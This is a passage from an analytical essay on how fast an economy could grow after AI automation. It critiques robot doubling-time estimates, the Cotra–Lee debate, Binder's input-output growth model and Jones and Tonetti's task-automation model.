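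A three- or fourfold gain therefore looks more defensible than a tenfold one, and it would still far exceed the growth of the American economy during the Second World War. But it would be a one-time gain. A tenfold rise over five years would mean growth of 58 per cent a year, and then that source of growth would run out, because there is a limit to how well people can work.

### A doubling every year

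For growth to continue, robots have to replace the people. Forethought estimates how fast robots could then multiply in two ways.

The first compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022 American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to produce $2.6 trillion of value added (sales minus the cost of purchased materials and services). At that rate, the buildings and equipment produce their own value in about two years, which Forethought treats as the doubling time. If each new machine started work immediately, the growth formula would give 1.4 years, but factories take time to build.

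Forethought then raises the figure to account for construction delays and labour costs, and lowers it because factories can run all night. AI management might cut it by a further factor of two to four, to about a year or less. That last adjustment relies on the same gains from better workers and firms as the tenfold estimate, so it is open to the same doubt. Without it, the figure stays near two years.

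The second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three shifts and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so if it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But a robot's price today includes only a small share of the cost of a factory that will last ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, their makers would have to pay for new factories much sooner, and building them quickly would cost more. Forethought raises the estimate to one to two years for these reasons, then halves it because AI would replace expensive engineers and managers.

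It rightly puts less weight on this method, because the $240,000 assumes today's wages. Abundant robots would make each extra robot less valuable. In the standard formula, quadrupling labour without adding machines cuts the value of an extra worker by a third.

Forethought's headline figure for the doubling time is one year, and Binder's calculation for the whole economy gives a similar figure. Yet Forethought's appendix concludes with "a few years, rather than months or decades". After ten years, there would be about 1,000 times as many robots if their number doubled every year, but ten times as many if it doubled every three years.

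The slower figure has more support from history. Forethought notes that products in heavy demand, such as solar panels and electric cars, have doubled about every two years. According to IFR, the number of industrial robots in use grew by 9 per cent in 2025, to 5 million, a rate that would double it in eight years. This growth happened while robots needed people to build and operate them, so it is little evidence of the fastest possible rate, but it does show how large a change the one-year figure requires.

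### Why doublings might get shorter

If robots become half as expensive to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Forethought uses learning curves from other industries to estimate how often costs would halve. Costs halve after about three doublings of cumulative effort in the economy as a whole, and after a fifth of a doubling for computer chips, which are a well-known exception. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles.

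Suppose the number of robots takes a year to double at first, and that both costs and the doubling time halve after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the three after that take nine months. The number of robots rises 512-fold in just over five years. If costs stayed the same, that would take nine years.

Learning could easily be slower. At the rate of the Liberty shipyards, where each doubling cut labour by 10 per cent, halving costs would take more than six doublings. Forethought also extends its curves across nine orders of magnitude, starting from fewer than 100,000 humanoids ever made. But a robot factory consists mostly of ordinary machinery, motors and buildings, which engineers have been making cheaper for over a century. Doubling the world's experience with these takes vastly more production than doubling its experience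 with humanoids.

A single component whose cost didn't fall could also stop the acceleration. If robots got cheaper every year but the plants that refine their metals did not, refining would take up a growing share of the cost of growth. Forethought acknowledges this risk for factories and infrastructure. It expects energy to limit the final number of robots long before raw materials do, and calculates that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoids that used as little energy as people. This calculation gives a distant upper limit on the number of robots, but it doesn't show that mines and power stations could expand quickly enough to approach that limit.

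### Microscopic factories

Forethought's last stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines assemble almost any structure that physics allows. Smaller things tend to reproduce faster because they have more surface area, relative to their size, for taking in material. Some bacteria double their numbers in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Forethought concludes that robot populations, at their fastest, could double in days or weeks.

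Living things prove that matter can copy itself that fast, but not that anyone could design a fast copier that also builds turbines and chips. A fruit fly starts with ready-made sugar and protein and makes only more fruit flies. Forethought suggests that tiny replicators could take instructions from AI and build larger machines in steps, but nobody has a working design. Energy is another obstacle. A solar panel now takes roughly a year to generate the energy used to make it, so an economy that ran on such panels couldn't double every week.

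This stage is much more speculative than the others because it would take a series of inventions whose difficulty nobody can estimate, whereas automated factories would extend existing machines. It might also come earlier than Forethought's order implies, if the chemistry proved easier for very capable AI than building millions of robots.

### How long AI would need people

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra defines this as AI systems having enough robots, mines, power stations and chip plants to keep expanding if everyone died. She thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it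 never happens.

Lee's main evidence is that robots have spread slowly even when they work. Six years ago he watched delivery robots from the company Starship carry lunches around a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. They worked well, and the company has grown a lot, but most places still don't have them. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, but replacing most taxis will still take years.

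Yet Lee thinks production would grow fast, taking 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Going from 1,000 robots to 100 million in that time means doubling the number every 7 to 14 months, about as fast as Forethought expects. Lee and Forethought disagree mainly about when a good enough robot will exist and whether robots will ever do the last few tasks.

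Cotra suspects that the bodies of today's humanoid robots are already good enough and that better AI would quickly make them useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also far behind. Human hands have a dense sense of touch and heal when cut, and a person can work for decades, while a robot might need a new elbow motor after a week. Durability affects how fast the number of robots can grow. If factories make 69 robots a year for every 100 in use, the number doubles in a year. If 50 of every 100 also wear out each year, doubling takes more than three and a half years.

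They also disagree about how many people would still be needed. Cotra asks whether a few thousand could be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions because the remaining jobs are scattered. His examples are someone who has to be at a particular mine in Chile and someone who has to crawl under a building to connect a cable. He expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs, with people doing the rest.

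Growth could still be very fast in Lee's scenario. If machines did 99 per cent of every job, one person could do the remaining work of a hundred jobs, so the same workforce could in principle support a hundred times the output. The real figure would be lower, since a person needed for five minutes a day at a remote mine can't spend the rest of the day at other mines. Lee also accepts that AI could direct a whole society of people wearing cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them, although he hopes people would refuse.

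Chip plants raise the problem of tacit knowledge. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on those workers' skills because doing so is profitable, and that future AI will learn unfamiliar jobs quickly by trial and error. The first reply is convincing for valuable work at a company like TSMC, but weaker for the thousands of small suppliers whose skills nobody has much reason to record.

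Cotra expects regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks to delay adoption in the AI industry by no more than a couple of years once AI is capable enough. She argues that AI companies like new technology and can take over slow suppliers' work themselves. That may be right for chip design, but her definition of the AI industry also includes mines and power stations, and American power stations already wait about five years to connect to the grid.

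Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments are rising rapidly, but Counterpoint Research found that over 60 per cent of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection and research. Most of the third quarter's growth came from parks, shops and other public places, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Li (2026) argues in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* that the test is now whether humanoids can work reliably and cheaply enough to justify making so many. Cotra would rather track how many people AI production still depends on, which she guesses is tens of millions today.

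## A fully automated economy calculated from industrial accounts

Cotra and Lee disagree about when machines will be able to do without people. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes full automation and calculates how fast production could grow afterwards. Forethought's estimate relied on a single total for American factories. Binder also counts the mines, power stations, warehouses and roads that factories need, which raises the capital stock from Forethought's $5.4 trillion to about $34 trillion.

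### Input-output tables

An input-output table lists how much each industry buys from every other industry. The column for aircraft, for example, shows how many cents' worth of aluminium, electronics and electricity go into a dollar's worth of aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), he used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how quickly industry could prepare for a war with the Soviet Union.

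The tables take years to compile, so the latest detailed American set covers 2017. It divides the economy into about 400 industries. Binder combines it with official figures for the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how fast they wear out. The entries are in dollars, but the price of any one good doesn't affect the answer. If steel cost twice as much, a dollar would buy half as much of it, and every entry for steel would change to match.

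This method is stricter than the standard production formula, in which plentiful labour can partly make up for scarce machines. In an input-output table, each industry uses its inputs in fixed proportions, so a car maker with twice as many robots but no extra steel makes no extra cars.

### The maximum growth rate

Binder leaves out foreign trade and, to begin with, consumption. Output then has only three uses:

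output = inputs used up + replacements for worn-out capital + new capital

To apply this to hundreds of industries at once, let v be the list of their yearly outputs. A, D and B are tables of numbers (matrices). For each unit that an industry produces in a year, A gives the inputs it uses up, D the capital it has to replace and B the stock of capital it needs. If every industry grows at the rate g, the economy has to add g times its existing capital each year, which is gBv. The balance is therefore v = Av + Dv + gBv, or

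(I − A − D)v = gBv

where I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1. The left side is the output that remains after producers have used up their inputs and replaced what wore out. The right side is the new capital that growth requires. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the mix of industries that makes g as large as possible. That g is the fastest growth the economy can sustain with its present methods.

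An economy with only one good makes this easier to follow. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that making 100 machines a year uses up 45 of them as inputs and wears out another 5, which leaves 50 to add to the stock. Each machine of yearly output needs 0.85 machines of capital, so the 50 new ones support another 59 machines of yearly output. In the formula,

g = (1 − 0.45 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.59

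and output doubles in 0.693/0.59 years, or about 1.2 years. Output after one year is 80 per cent higher, not 59 per cent, because new machines start making further machines straight away.

If new capital takes half a year to install, the economy has to set aside capital now for its output in six months, which will be e^(0.5g) times today's, where g is the annual growth rate. The balance becomes 0.5 = 0.85 × g × e^(0.5g), and g falls to about 0.47, so output doubles in about a year and a half.

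Longer delays also reduce the gain from better machines. Halving the capital needed per unit of output would double g if there were no delay, but with a two-year installation delay it raises g only from 0.31 to 0.46.

With more than one good, the economy also has to produce them in the right proportions. In a simple example, an economy makes only machinery and electricity, and its capital never wears out. Making a unit of machinery uses up 0.3 units of machinery and 0.2 of electricity, and requires 0.5 units of machinery as capital. Making a unit of electricity uses up only 0.1 units of electricity but requires 3 units of machinery as capital, because power stations are expensive.

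The economy grows fastest when it produces 9 units of machinery for every 2 of electricity. Machinery makers use 1.8 units of the electricity and power stations use the other 0.2. Machinery makers also use up 2.7 units of machinery, which leaves 6.3 to add to a capital stock of 10.5, so the growth rate g is 0.6. Power stations need few inputs to run, but they are slow to expand because they require 6 of the 10.5 units of capital to produce only 2 of the 11 units of output.

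### What the American accounts give

This balance includes no people, so Binder has to replace their labour. He adds two industries to the tables, robot making and data centres, and converts each industry's wage bill into demand for their products. One robot body costing $30,000 does the physical work of about four people, because it runs day and night. The table gives the results from Binder's May 2026 revision. Each row adds a complication to the row above, and the columns differ in how intensively the economy uses its plant.

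| Growth rate a year | Plant used as now | Full capacity, present shifts | Day and night, with stops for maintenance | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Paying for robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays in building and installing | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

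Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between the last two columns. If it reinvested all its output, it would grow at 0.59 to 0.95 a year and double in nine months to 1.2 years. If some output went to consumption, it would grow at about 0.32 to 0.57 a year and double in 1.2 to 2.2 years.

The lower end of each range is more plausible. For manufacturing, the third column is based on what factories told the Census Bureau they could produce in an emergency, and it allows for tool changes and cooling, whereas the last column assumes that machines never stop. Binder also assumes that machines wear out with age, regardless of how heavily they are used. If wear instead rose in proportion to output, growth would be about 0.025 lower in the third column and 0.09 lower in the last.

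Results for other rich countries are similar. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser accounts for 18 countries and set aside Britain and Ireland, whose capital figures look unreliable. The rest ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54. He could not find reliable accounts for China, but expects it to be somewhat faster because its factories use more labour and less capital.

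The fastest-growing economy would devote much more of its output to construction, machinery and basic metals than America's does. Construction would rise from 4.7 per cent of output to 19.5 per cent, machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent and basic metals from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent. Robot making would account for only 1.4 per cent and data centres 0.5 per cent.

The cost of robots and chips affects growth more than those last two small shares suggest. In Binder's own results, making robot bodies ten times as expensive and giving every AI worker ten times as much computing cuts the growth rate in the third column from 0.79 to 0.46, though output would still double in a year and a half. Binder therefore goes too far when he concludes from the small shares that even a tenfold rise in these costs would not affect growth significantly.

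### Ore

Miners dig the best deposits first, so an economy that kept doubling would have to mine poorer ones. If ore contains half as much metal, miners must dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal. Binder assumes that the capital a mine needs rises in proportion.

Copper is the biggest problem among the common metals. Ore mined today contains about 0.5 per cent copper, down from 2 per cent in 1900. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, in wires, buildings and machines, so doubling the capital stock would take about as much copper as people have ever mined. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates the ore grade at the mines that would supply the last of that copper.

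| Size of economy | Copper in the ore | Mining capital per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 1 |
| 5 times today's | 0.25% | 2 times |
| 10 times today's | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

Once copper makes up only about 0.1 per cent of the rock, it no longer forms separate grains. Its atoms are scattered through ordinary rock, and getting them out could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

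Even so, poorer ore hardly slows growth in the calculation, because mining metals uses little of the economy's capital. Making copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines ten times as capital-intensive lowers g only from 0.79 to 0.77. Iron, which a growing economy needs far more of, is plentiful even at ten times today's output. Aluminium can also replace copper in most wiring. An aluminium cable must be thicker to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much.

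Some rarer metals have no such easy substitute. Dysprosium keeps the magnets in powerful motors working when they get hot, and it occurs mixed with much more common rare earths. An economy with five or ten times today's demand for magnets might have to mine and process 50 to 100 times the weight of the dysprosium it needs, then store or discard most of the rest. Motors can run without dysprosium, but they perform considerably worse.

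### Oil and its replacements

Oil is a much tighter limit. The world has already burned about half of the oil it can recover with current technology, and around 1,500 billion barrels remain. Binder estimates that building a second economy the size of today's would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. An economy five times today's size would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, more than remains. Natural gas would last for several doublings of the economy and coal for many more, but burning them on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

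Binder therefore also calculates growth for an economy that runs entirely on electricity. Electric motors waste much less energy than engines, so switching everything over raises electricity demand by only 42 per cent. The main expense is the power stations, which reduce growth with plant running day and night from 0.79 to 0.50 if all the electricity comes from nuclear power, and to 0.45 if it comes from solar panels with four hours of battery storage. Both figures use costs projected for 2030, and Binder accepts that four hours of storage is not enough for a reliable supply.

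The main results allow for much less than this. The row for costlier mining and energy is supposed to cover the move away from fossil fuels, yet it lowers growth only to 0.70. Starting from the solar figure of 0.45 and applying roughly the table's delays and consumption gives a rate of about 0.4 with everything reinvested and 0.2 with consumption. Output would then double in about 1.7 and 3.5 years, respectively. This calculation is rough, but 0.2 seems a better estimate than 0.32 for a country that gives up fossil fuels using technology available around 2030.

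Binder points out in a later instalment of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that the energy needed to make solar panels also limits growth. If panels take a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, g cannot exceed 1, and output cannot double in less than about eight months, even if nothing else limits growth.

### Waiting and consuming

Delays slow growth less than the long waits for turbines and grid connections might suggest. A factory that takes a year to build ties up its materials for about six months on average, because they keep arriving until just before it opens. The main results are based on an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment.

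Growth would still be fast with much longer delays. If materials for buildings waited two years on average and equipment waited six months, g would be 0.46 with plant running day and night. A two-year average wait means about four years of construction, a little longer than TSMC's first plant in Arizona took to reach volume production. So even if every building in the economy took as long as an American chip plant, output could double in a year and a half, assuming, as the calculation does, that companies started enough projects in advance.

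How much people consume matters more. Binder uses a standard formula, due to the economist Frank Ramsey, for the growth rate a society would choose:

chosen growth rate = (g − ρ) / η

Here ρ measures impatience, including the fear that some disaster will make saving pointless, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The last row of the main table matches a ρ of about 0.1 and an η of about 1.5. At those values, people would reinvest a little over half of what the economy could spare for growth.

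Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of their investment only replaces things that have worn out. If they consumed four-fifths of what was left after replacement, an economy capable of growing at 0.59 a year would grow at only about 0.13 and double every five years or so, which is still several times faster than today.

Binder expects them to save much more, because countries and companies that reinvested less would fall behind. If two equal countries could each grow at up to 0.8 a year, but one reinvested everything and the other only half, the first would produce twice as much as the second after two years. He calculates that output would double every 20 months if half were reinvested, which he considers a cautious assumption. That doubling time corresponds to a maximum rate of about 0.83 a year, towards the top of his range.

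### Getting there from today's economy

All these rates are for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. America has far too many shops and offices and far too few machine-tool factories for that. Binder built a second model to find out how long the change would take. It divides the economy into 71 industries and calculates the best possible path, with an imaginary planner setting each industry's output and investment at every moment. The planner has to keep consumption at today's level.

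A simpler calculation shows why even a small start could be enough. Suppose investors put 13 per cent of GDP, about what America now spends on buildings and equipment, into a separate automated economy that reinvests all its output. Binder finds that total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1 per cent, it takes about twelve years. The smaller investment must double about seven times to match the larger one, which takes about seven years at these growth rates.

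In the fuller model, output of machinery and basic metals doubles within months. These industries are tiny compared with what rapid growth needs, so the planner can divert a lot of resources to them at once. Of the important industries, utilities, which are mostly electricity, take the longest to double. Electricity is already a large industry, so there is less to divert to it from elsewhere, and power stations need a lot of capital per unit of output. Because everything else needs electricity, Binder treats its growth as the best single measure of how fast the whole economy is expanding.

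Electricity output doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3 if people reinvest half of output, run plant day and night and face a half-year construction delay. By the second doubling, the economy has almost reached the mix of industries that grows fastest. If people reinvest 30 per cent and the delay is a year, the first doubling takes almost seven years. Reinvesting more than about 70 per cent hardly helps, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. Tearing down offices and shops for parts saves a few months at most. Most of the surplus buildings are homes, which people are using and would make poor factories.

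The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year. Binder finds this broadly comparable to Denain and Rivière's forecast, which he gives as 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 after a surge in demand. His own timeline, however, starts when full automation arrives.

Doubling electricity output in 4.3 years means growth of about 17 per cent a year, the rate at which Chinese steel output grew in the 2000s. American electricity output hardly grew between 2007 and 2021. The United States has about 1,300 GW of generating capacity, so doubling it would mean adding around 300 GW a year, four to five times what the world's gas-turbine makers can build annually. China came close to that pace in 2024, when it added more than 270 GW of solar panels, though a gigawatt of solar produces much less electricity over a year than a gigawatt of gas.

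Four years is still optimistic for a real market. Real companies, like the turbine makers, hesitate to expand because, unlike the planner, they don't know that the boom will last. Binder acknowledges that investors might be slow to start and that the first automated building projects would take longer than later ones. He also points out that companies will probably have moved a long way towards automation before AI can do everything, which would shorten the transition.

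### Factories designed without people in mind

Binder's main results assume the production methods of 2017, with machines replacing workers as the only change. He later estimated how much faster an economy could grow if it chose its methods to suit cheap labour and expensive capital. This estimate uses a separate building time for each industry and starts from a growth rate of 0.68 before any change in methods.

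The most convincing change is to remove spending on things that only people need from the accounts, which raises growth from 0.68 to 0.88. A mining company without employees, for example, has no use for an office block, a payroll department, driver's cabs or lunches.

Building less durable machines also saves resources. A machine that lasts 30 years makes sense when the economy doubles every few decades. If the economy doubles every year, it will be a billion times larger by the time the machine wears out, so for nearly all of its working life the machine will be a negligible part of the economy. Two cheap machines that last a few years would be better.

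Binder also assumes that AI can bring average factories closer to the best ones, and that companies can use more labour and less machinery, since he estimates that robot labour would cost about 8 per cent of today's wages. All four changes together give a growth rate of 1.28 to 1.41.

A fully automated economy might grow faster if it went back to older kinds of factory. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with equipment, which raises output per worker but requires more capital per tonne of product. As a result, the maximum growth rate that Binder calculates from American accounts has more than halved since 1947. If robots are cheap, a steel mill that needs ten times the labour but much less machinery might be the better choice.

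To test this, Binder used a computer to select the best method for each of 97 comparable products from the accounts for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. With the other savings included, the growth rate reached 1.69 to 1.84 a year. His central estimate is that a redesigned economy would grow at a rate of between 1 and 2 a year, doubling every four to eight months.

Much of this is guesswork, and Binder describes it as a grab bag of different effects. The AI model Claude supplied the limits on how far engineers could cut the cost of each type of equipment, and no measurements support them. Binder also assumes that AI removes every delay caused by permits, although the developers of the SunZia power line spent 17 years on planning and permits. Old plants may look cheap partly because they lacked modern pollution and safety equipment, and much of the know-how for running them has been lost. The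 step from 0.68 to 0.88 is reasonably sound, but the later ones only suggest that today's methods are probably not the fastest available.

### Hidden shortages

The official capital figures cover only about 70 broad groups of industries, so each of the 398 industries in the main calculation uses the average for its group. A chip plant, for example, is assumed to need the same amount of capital per dollar of output as other electronics factories. This averaging can lower the result as well as raise it. When Binder calculated the American rate from only 45 groups, it fell from 0.61 to 0.54, so more detailed accounts might well raise it.

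An average also hides shortages. Only a handful of manufacturers make the precise gears in a robot's joints. In the accounts, these gears are a small part of the machinery industry, and the equations let their output double as easily as the output of nuts and bolts. If gear production could grow by only 30 per cent a year and every robot needed the gears, robot production would soon slow to the same rate. Binder argues that the economy can afford to spend far more on chips because they are a small share of costs, and this would apply to gears too. But he accepts, commenting as djbinder, that a bottleneck could be "hidden within a larger sector" of his accounts.

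Ignoring trade creates a similar problem. The calculation treats parts that American factories import as if American companies made them, using the methods of the most similar American industry. This is harmless for steel beams, but for rare-earth magnets, which America has only recently begun trying to make in quantity again, it assumes that American companies already have skills that took Chinese companies decades to develop. A model of several countries trading with one another would be more realistic, and it would also show how much a country's growth depended on suppliers that might cut it off.

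Assuming fixed production methods could make the growth estimates too low or too high. The assumption leaves out savings from mass production, redesign and new technology, which would raise growth, but also any new problems that appear only when an industry is many times larger. Binder thinks the first effect is bigger and regards his rates as conservative. He expects that after a few doublings AI would have changed production so much that the 2017 accounts no longer described it. This is a reasonable argument that the rates are too low, but it also means that the calculation is a guide only to the first few doublings.

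### Who would want so much?

Consumers want only so many cars and other physical goods. This limit hardly matters for the first few years, because the fastest-growing economy mostly makes machines for its own expansion. Eventually, though, investors want to sell goods to consumers. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

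A tenfold increase is only three and a third doublings. At Binder's rates with consumption included, a world economy that had finished the transition would reach it in four to seven years. Demand could keep growing after that if governments competed for power or people found expensive new things to want. But industrial accounts can't predict political choices, such as a government building more factories because its rival does.

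Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that the analyses "show an industrial explosion is possible, but say very little about its likelihood". He is right, because the equations give only the maximum speed of growth and leave out voters, courts and nervous investors.

Binder's essay answers some of this with a different kind of argument. On regulation, he argues that competition would defeat a ban in any one state or country. Even if the United States and China agreed to stop, they would have to keep robots out of every other country, and the profits from breaking the agreement would keep growing. This makes a permanent worldwide ban look unlikely, but it gives less reason to expect rapid automation, since local rules on land and power lines have survived decades of competition between states.

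He also argues that slow adoption could only postpone rapid growth, and he calls a few years of extra delay "a rounding error" because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if the question is whether rapid growth will ever come, but three years is a long delay for a country whose rival has already started. If output doubles every year, that delay leaves the country with an eighth of the output it would otherwise have had on the same date.

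These results all depend on full automation. Binder argues that even if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers released from the other nineteen could move to that one, and production could grow twentyfold before running short of workers. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect such tasks to limit growth much more.

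## Growth when some tasks cannot be automated

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti agree with Binder that full automation would make growth explode, but they expect the period before it, when machines do most tasks and people still do the rest, to be long and fairly slow. Their model treats production as a long list of tasks, such as tilling soil, welding car bodies and negotiating contracts. Firms assign each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Production needs every task, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between tasks is below 1, so doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another.

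### Ten tasks, nine of them automated

A ten-task version of the model shows how much a single human task can limit output. At first, ten workers each do one unit of a different task, and output is 1. Machines then take over nine of the tasks and can do unlimited amounts of them. The nine displaced workers either stop working or move to the tenth task.

If σ is zero, tasks can't replace one another, so output equals the amount of the scarcest task. Despite the unlimited machines, output stays at 1 with one worker on the tenth task and rises to 10 only when all ten workers do it.

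If σ is 0.5, output follows the formula

output = 10 / (1/y₁ + 1/y₂ + ... + 1/y₁₀)

where each y is the amount done of one task. As an amount grows without limit, its fraction shrinks to zero, so nine of the ten fractions disappear. That leaves 10/(1/1), or 10, with one worker on the tenth task, and 10/(1/10), or 100, with all ten. The table adds the results for a σ of 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti use.

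| σ | Output if displaced workers stop working | Output if they move to the tenth task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |

Moving the workers multiplies output by ten whatever the value of σ. Binder's claim that production could grow twentyfold before the one task in twenty still done by people ran short of workers is the same calculation with twenty tasks and σ at zero. The claim therefore depends on people being able to move, not on optimistic assumptions about substitution. A displaced accountant might take years to learn how to rewire a factory, and might live far from it.

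The ceiling is high, but the economy needs a great many machines to get near it. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the machines can do 18 units of work. Workers add 10 units, which makes 28 in all, or 2.8 of each task, and output is 2.8. The tenth task doesn't limit output yet, because people still have time to help with the other nine. It does so only when the machines can do more than 90 units. At 900 units, output is 53, just over half the ceiling.

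Going from 18 units to 900 requires fifty times as many machines. Reaching that number would take about 130 years if the stock of machines grew by 3 per cent a year, and about 11 years if it doubled every two years. The forum post *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, by an engineer who builds AI systems, reports that South Korea's capital stock grew by about 13.2 per cent a year at its fastest. At that rate, the increase would take about 32 years.

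The engineer thinks capital could grow faster than that if skilled labour were free, because skilled labour makes up much of the cost of complicated machines. A hospital MRI scanner, for example, can cost over $1 million, largely because its magnet needs specialised equipment that manufacturers build in small numbers. Binder's industrial accounts support the general point.

### Automation since 1950

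In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm automates a task when a machine can do it as cheaply as a worker. The switch therefore saves nothing at first, but the savings grow as the machine improves faster than the worker. If a weld costs $1 by hand or by robot when a car maker switches, and robots then improve 3.6 per cent a year faster than people, a robot's weld will cost about 30 per cent less than a person's after ten years.

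This gives a simple formula for the growth of total factor productivity (TFP):

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' extra rate of improvement

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else that affects productivity. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the baseline was about −0.1 per cent a year. Capital's share averaged 35 per cent, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Together these give TFP growth of about 1.2 per cent a year, almost all of it from better machines.

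Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950. Machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did, but at least 87 per cent of TFP growth would have disappeared. The automated tasks would have become so cheap that hardly any income went to machines, and further improvements would have saved almost nothing. In car making, where the calculation starts in 1987, freezing automation would have removed at least 57 per cent of TFP growth.

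The calculation assumes that machines would have improved just as fast even with no new tasks to take over. The two economists acknowledge that companies would probably have done less or different research on machines in that case. The 87 per cent figure is therefore a way of dividing up past growth, and a poor guide to what a real ban on automation would have done.

It also relies on estimates from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, because no official statistics record what share of tasks machines do. For each industry, the tool listed 100 or more essential tasks that people could in principle do and that already existed in 1950. It then searched for evidence of how far firms had automated each task in each decade and gave a percentage. The average for private business rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks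 each year.

An average like this depends on how the tool divides the work. A list that split building maintenance into twenty tasks and steelmaking into two would make the economy look less automated. In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results and warned that the numbers could change. The numbers did change after that version, in which freezing automation removed essentially all TFP growth since 1950.

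The March version tests other values. Freezing automation removes at least 57 per cent of TFP growth if σ is 0.1, and more than all of it if σ is 0.5, which means productivity would have fallen. If ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate is twice the true rate, the minimum lead of machines over people shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the finding loses nearly all its support. Moving work to machines plausibly produced much of America's productivity growth, but the share is very uncertain.

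There is better evidence that σ is below 1. Most studies find that labour and capital are complements, with elasticities between about 0.3 and 0.7, and σ should be lower still, because those estimates include firms switching tasks from people to machines. Computers' share of American business income also suggests that σ is below 1. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computers could easily replace everything else, that share would have grown.

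### Two forecasts

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of each year's output pays for research, which improves machines. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. They run the model at two speeds of automation, one based on American business as a whole and the other on the computer industry, where automation has been much faster. The table gives the results from the March version.

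| | Past patterns continue | Whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' extra rate of improvement | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Remaining human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Income in 2040, compared with steady 2% growth | 3% higher | 2.4 times as high |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Explodes around 2060 |

"Explodes" means that income in the model becomes infinite on a certain date. This cannot happen in reality, so the date only marks roughly when growth would become too fast for the model to describe. This result also assumes that machines eventually do every task. If 3 per cent of tasks always needed people, growth would eventually fall to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve.

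*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a set of slides from May, revises both forecasts slightly upward. Growth reaches 3 per cent later this century if past patterns continue, and 13 per cent by 2040 in the computer version, labelled "Moore's Law Everywhere". Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, so he is sceptical mainly about how fast the change will come.

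Whether growth eventually explodes depends on the strength of the feedback, which the economists call Φ. If Φ is below 1, each round of growth causes a smaller one, and growth settles at

long-run growth = Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, which they set at 1 per cent a year. Past patterns give a Φ of 0.95, so growth would settle at 19 per cent a year. That is almost the rate that Clancy and Besiroglu called explosive, but the model takes so long to approach it that growth is still only 2.5 per cent in 2075. If Φ were 0.90, growth would settle at 9 per cent, and above 1 it has no limit. The economists' rough formula for Φ gives 1.3 if σ is 0.5 instead of 0.3. The cautious forecast is therefore very close to the point at which growth would eventually explode, although it would remain slow for decades.

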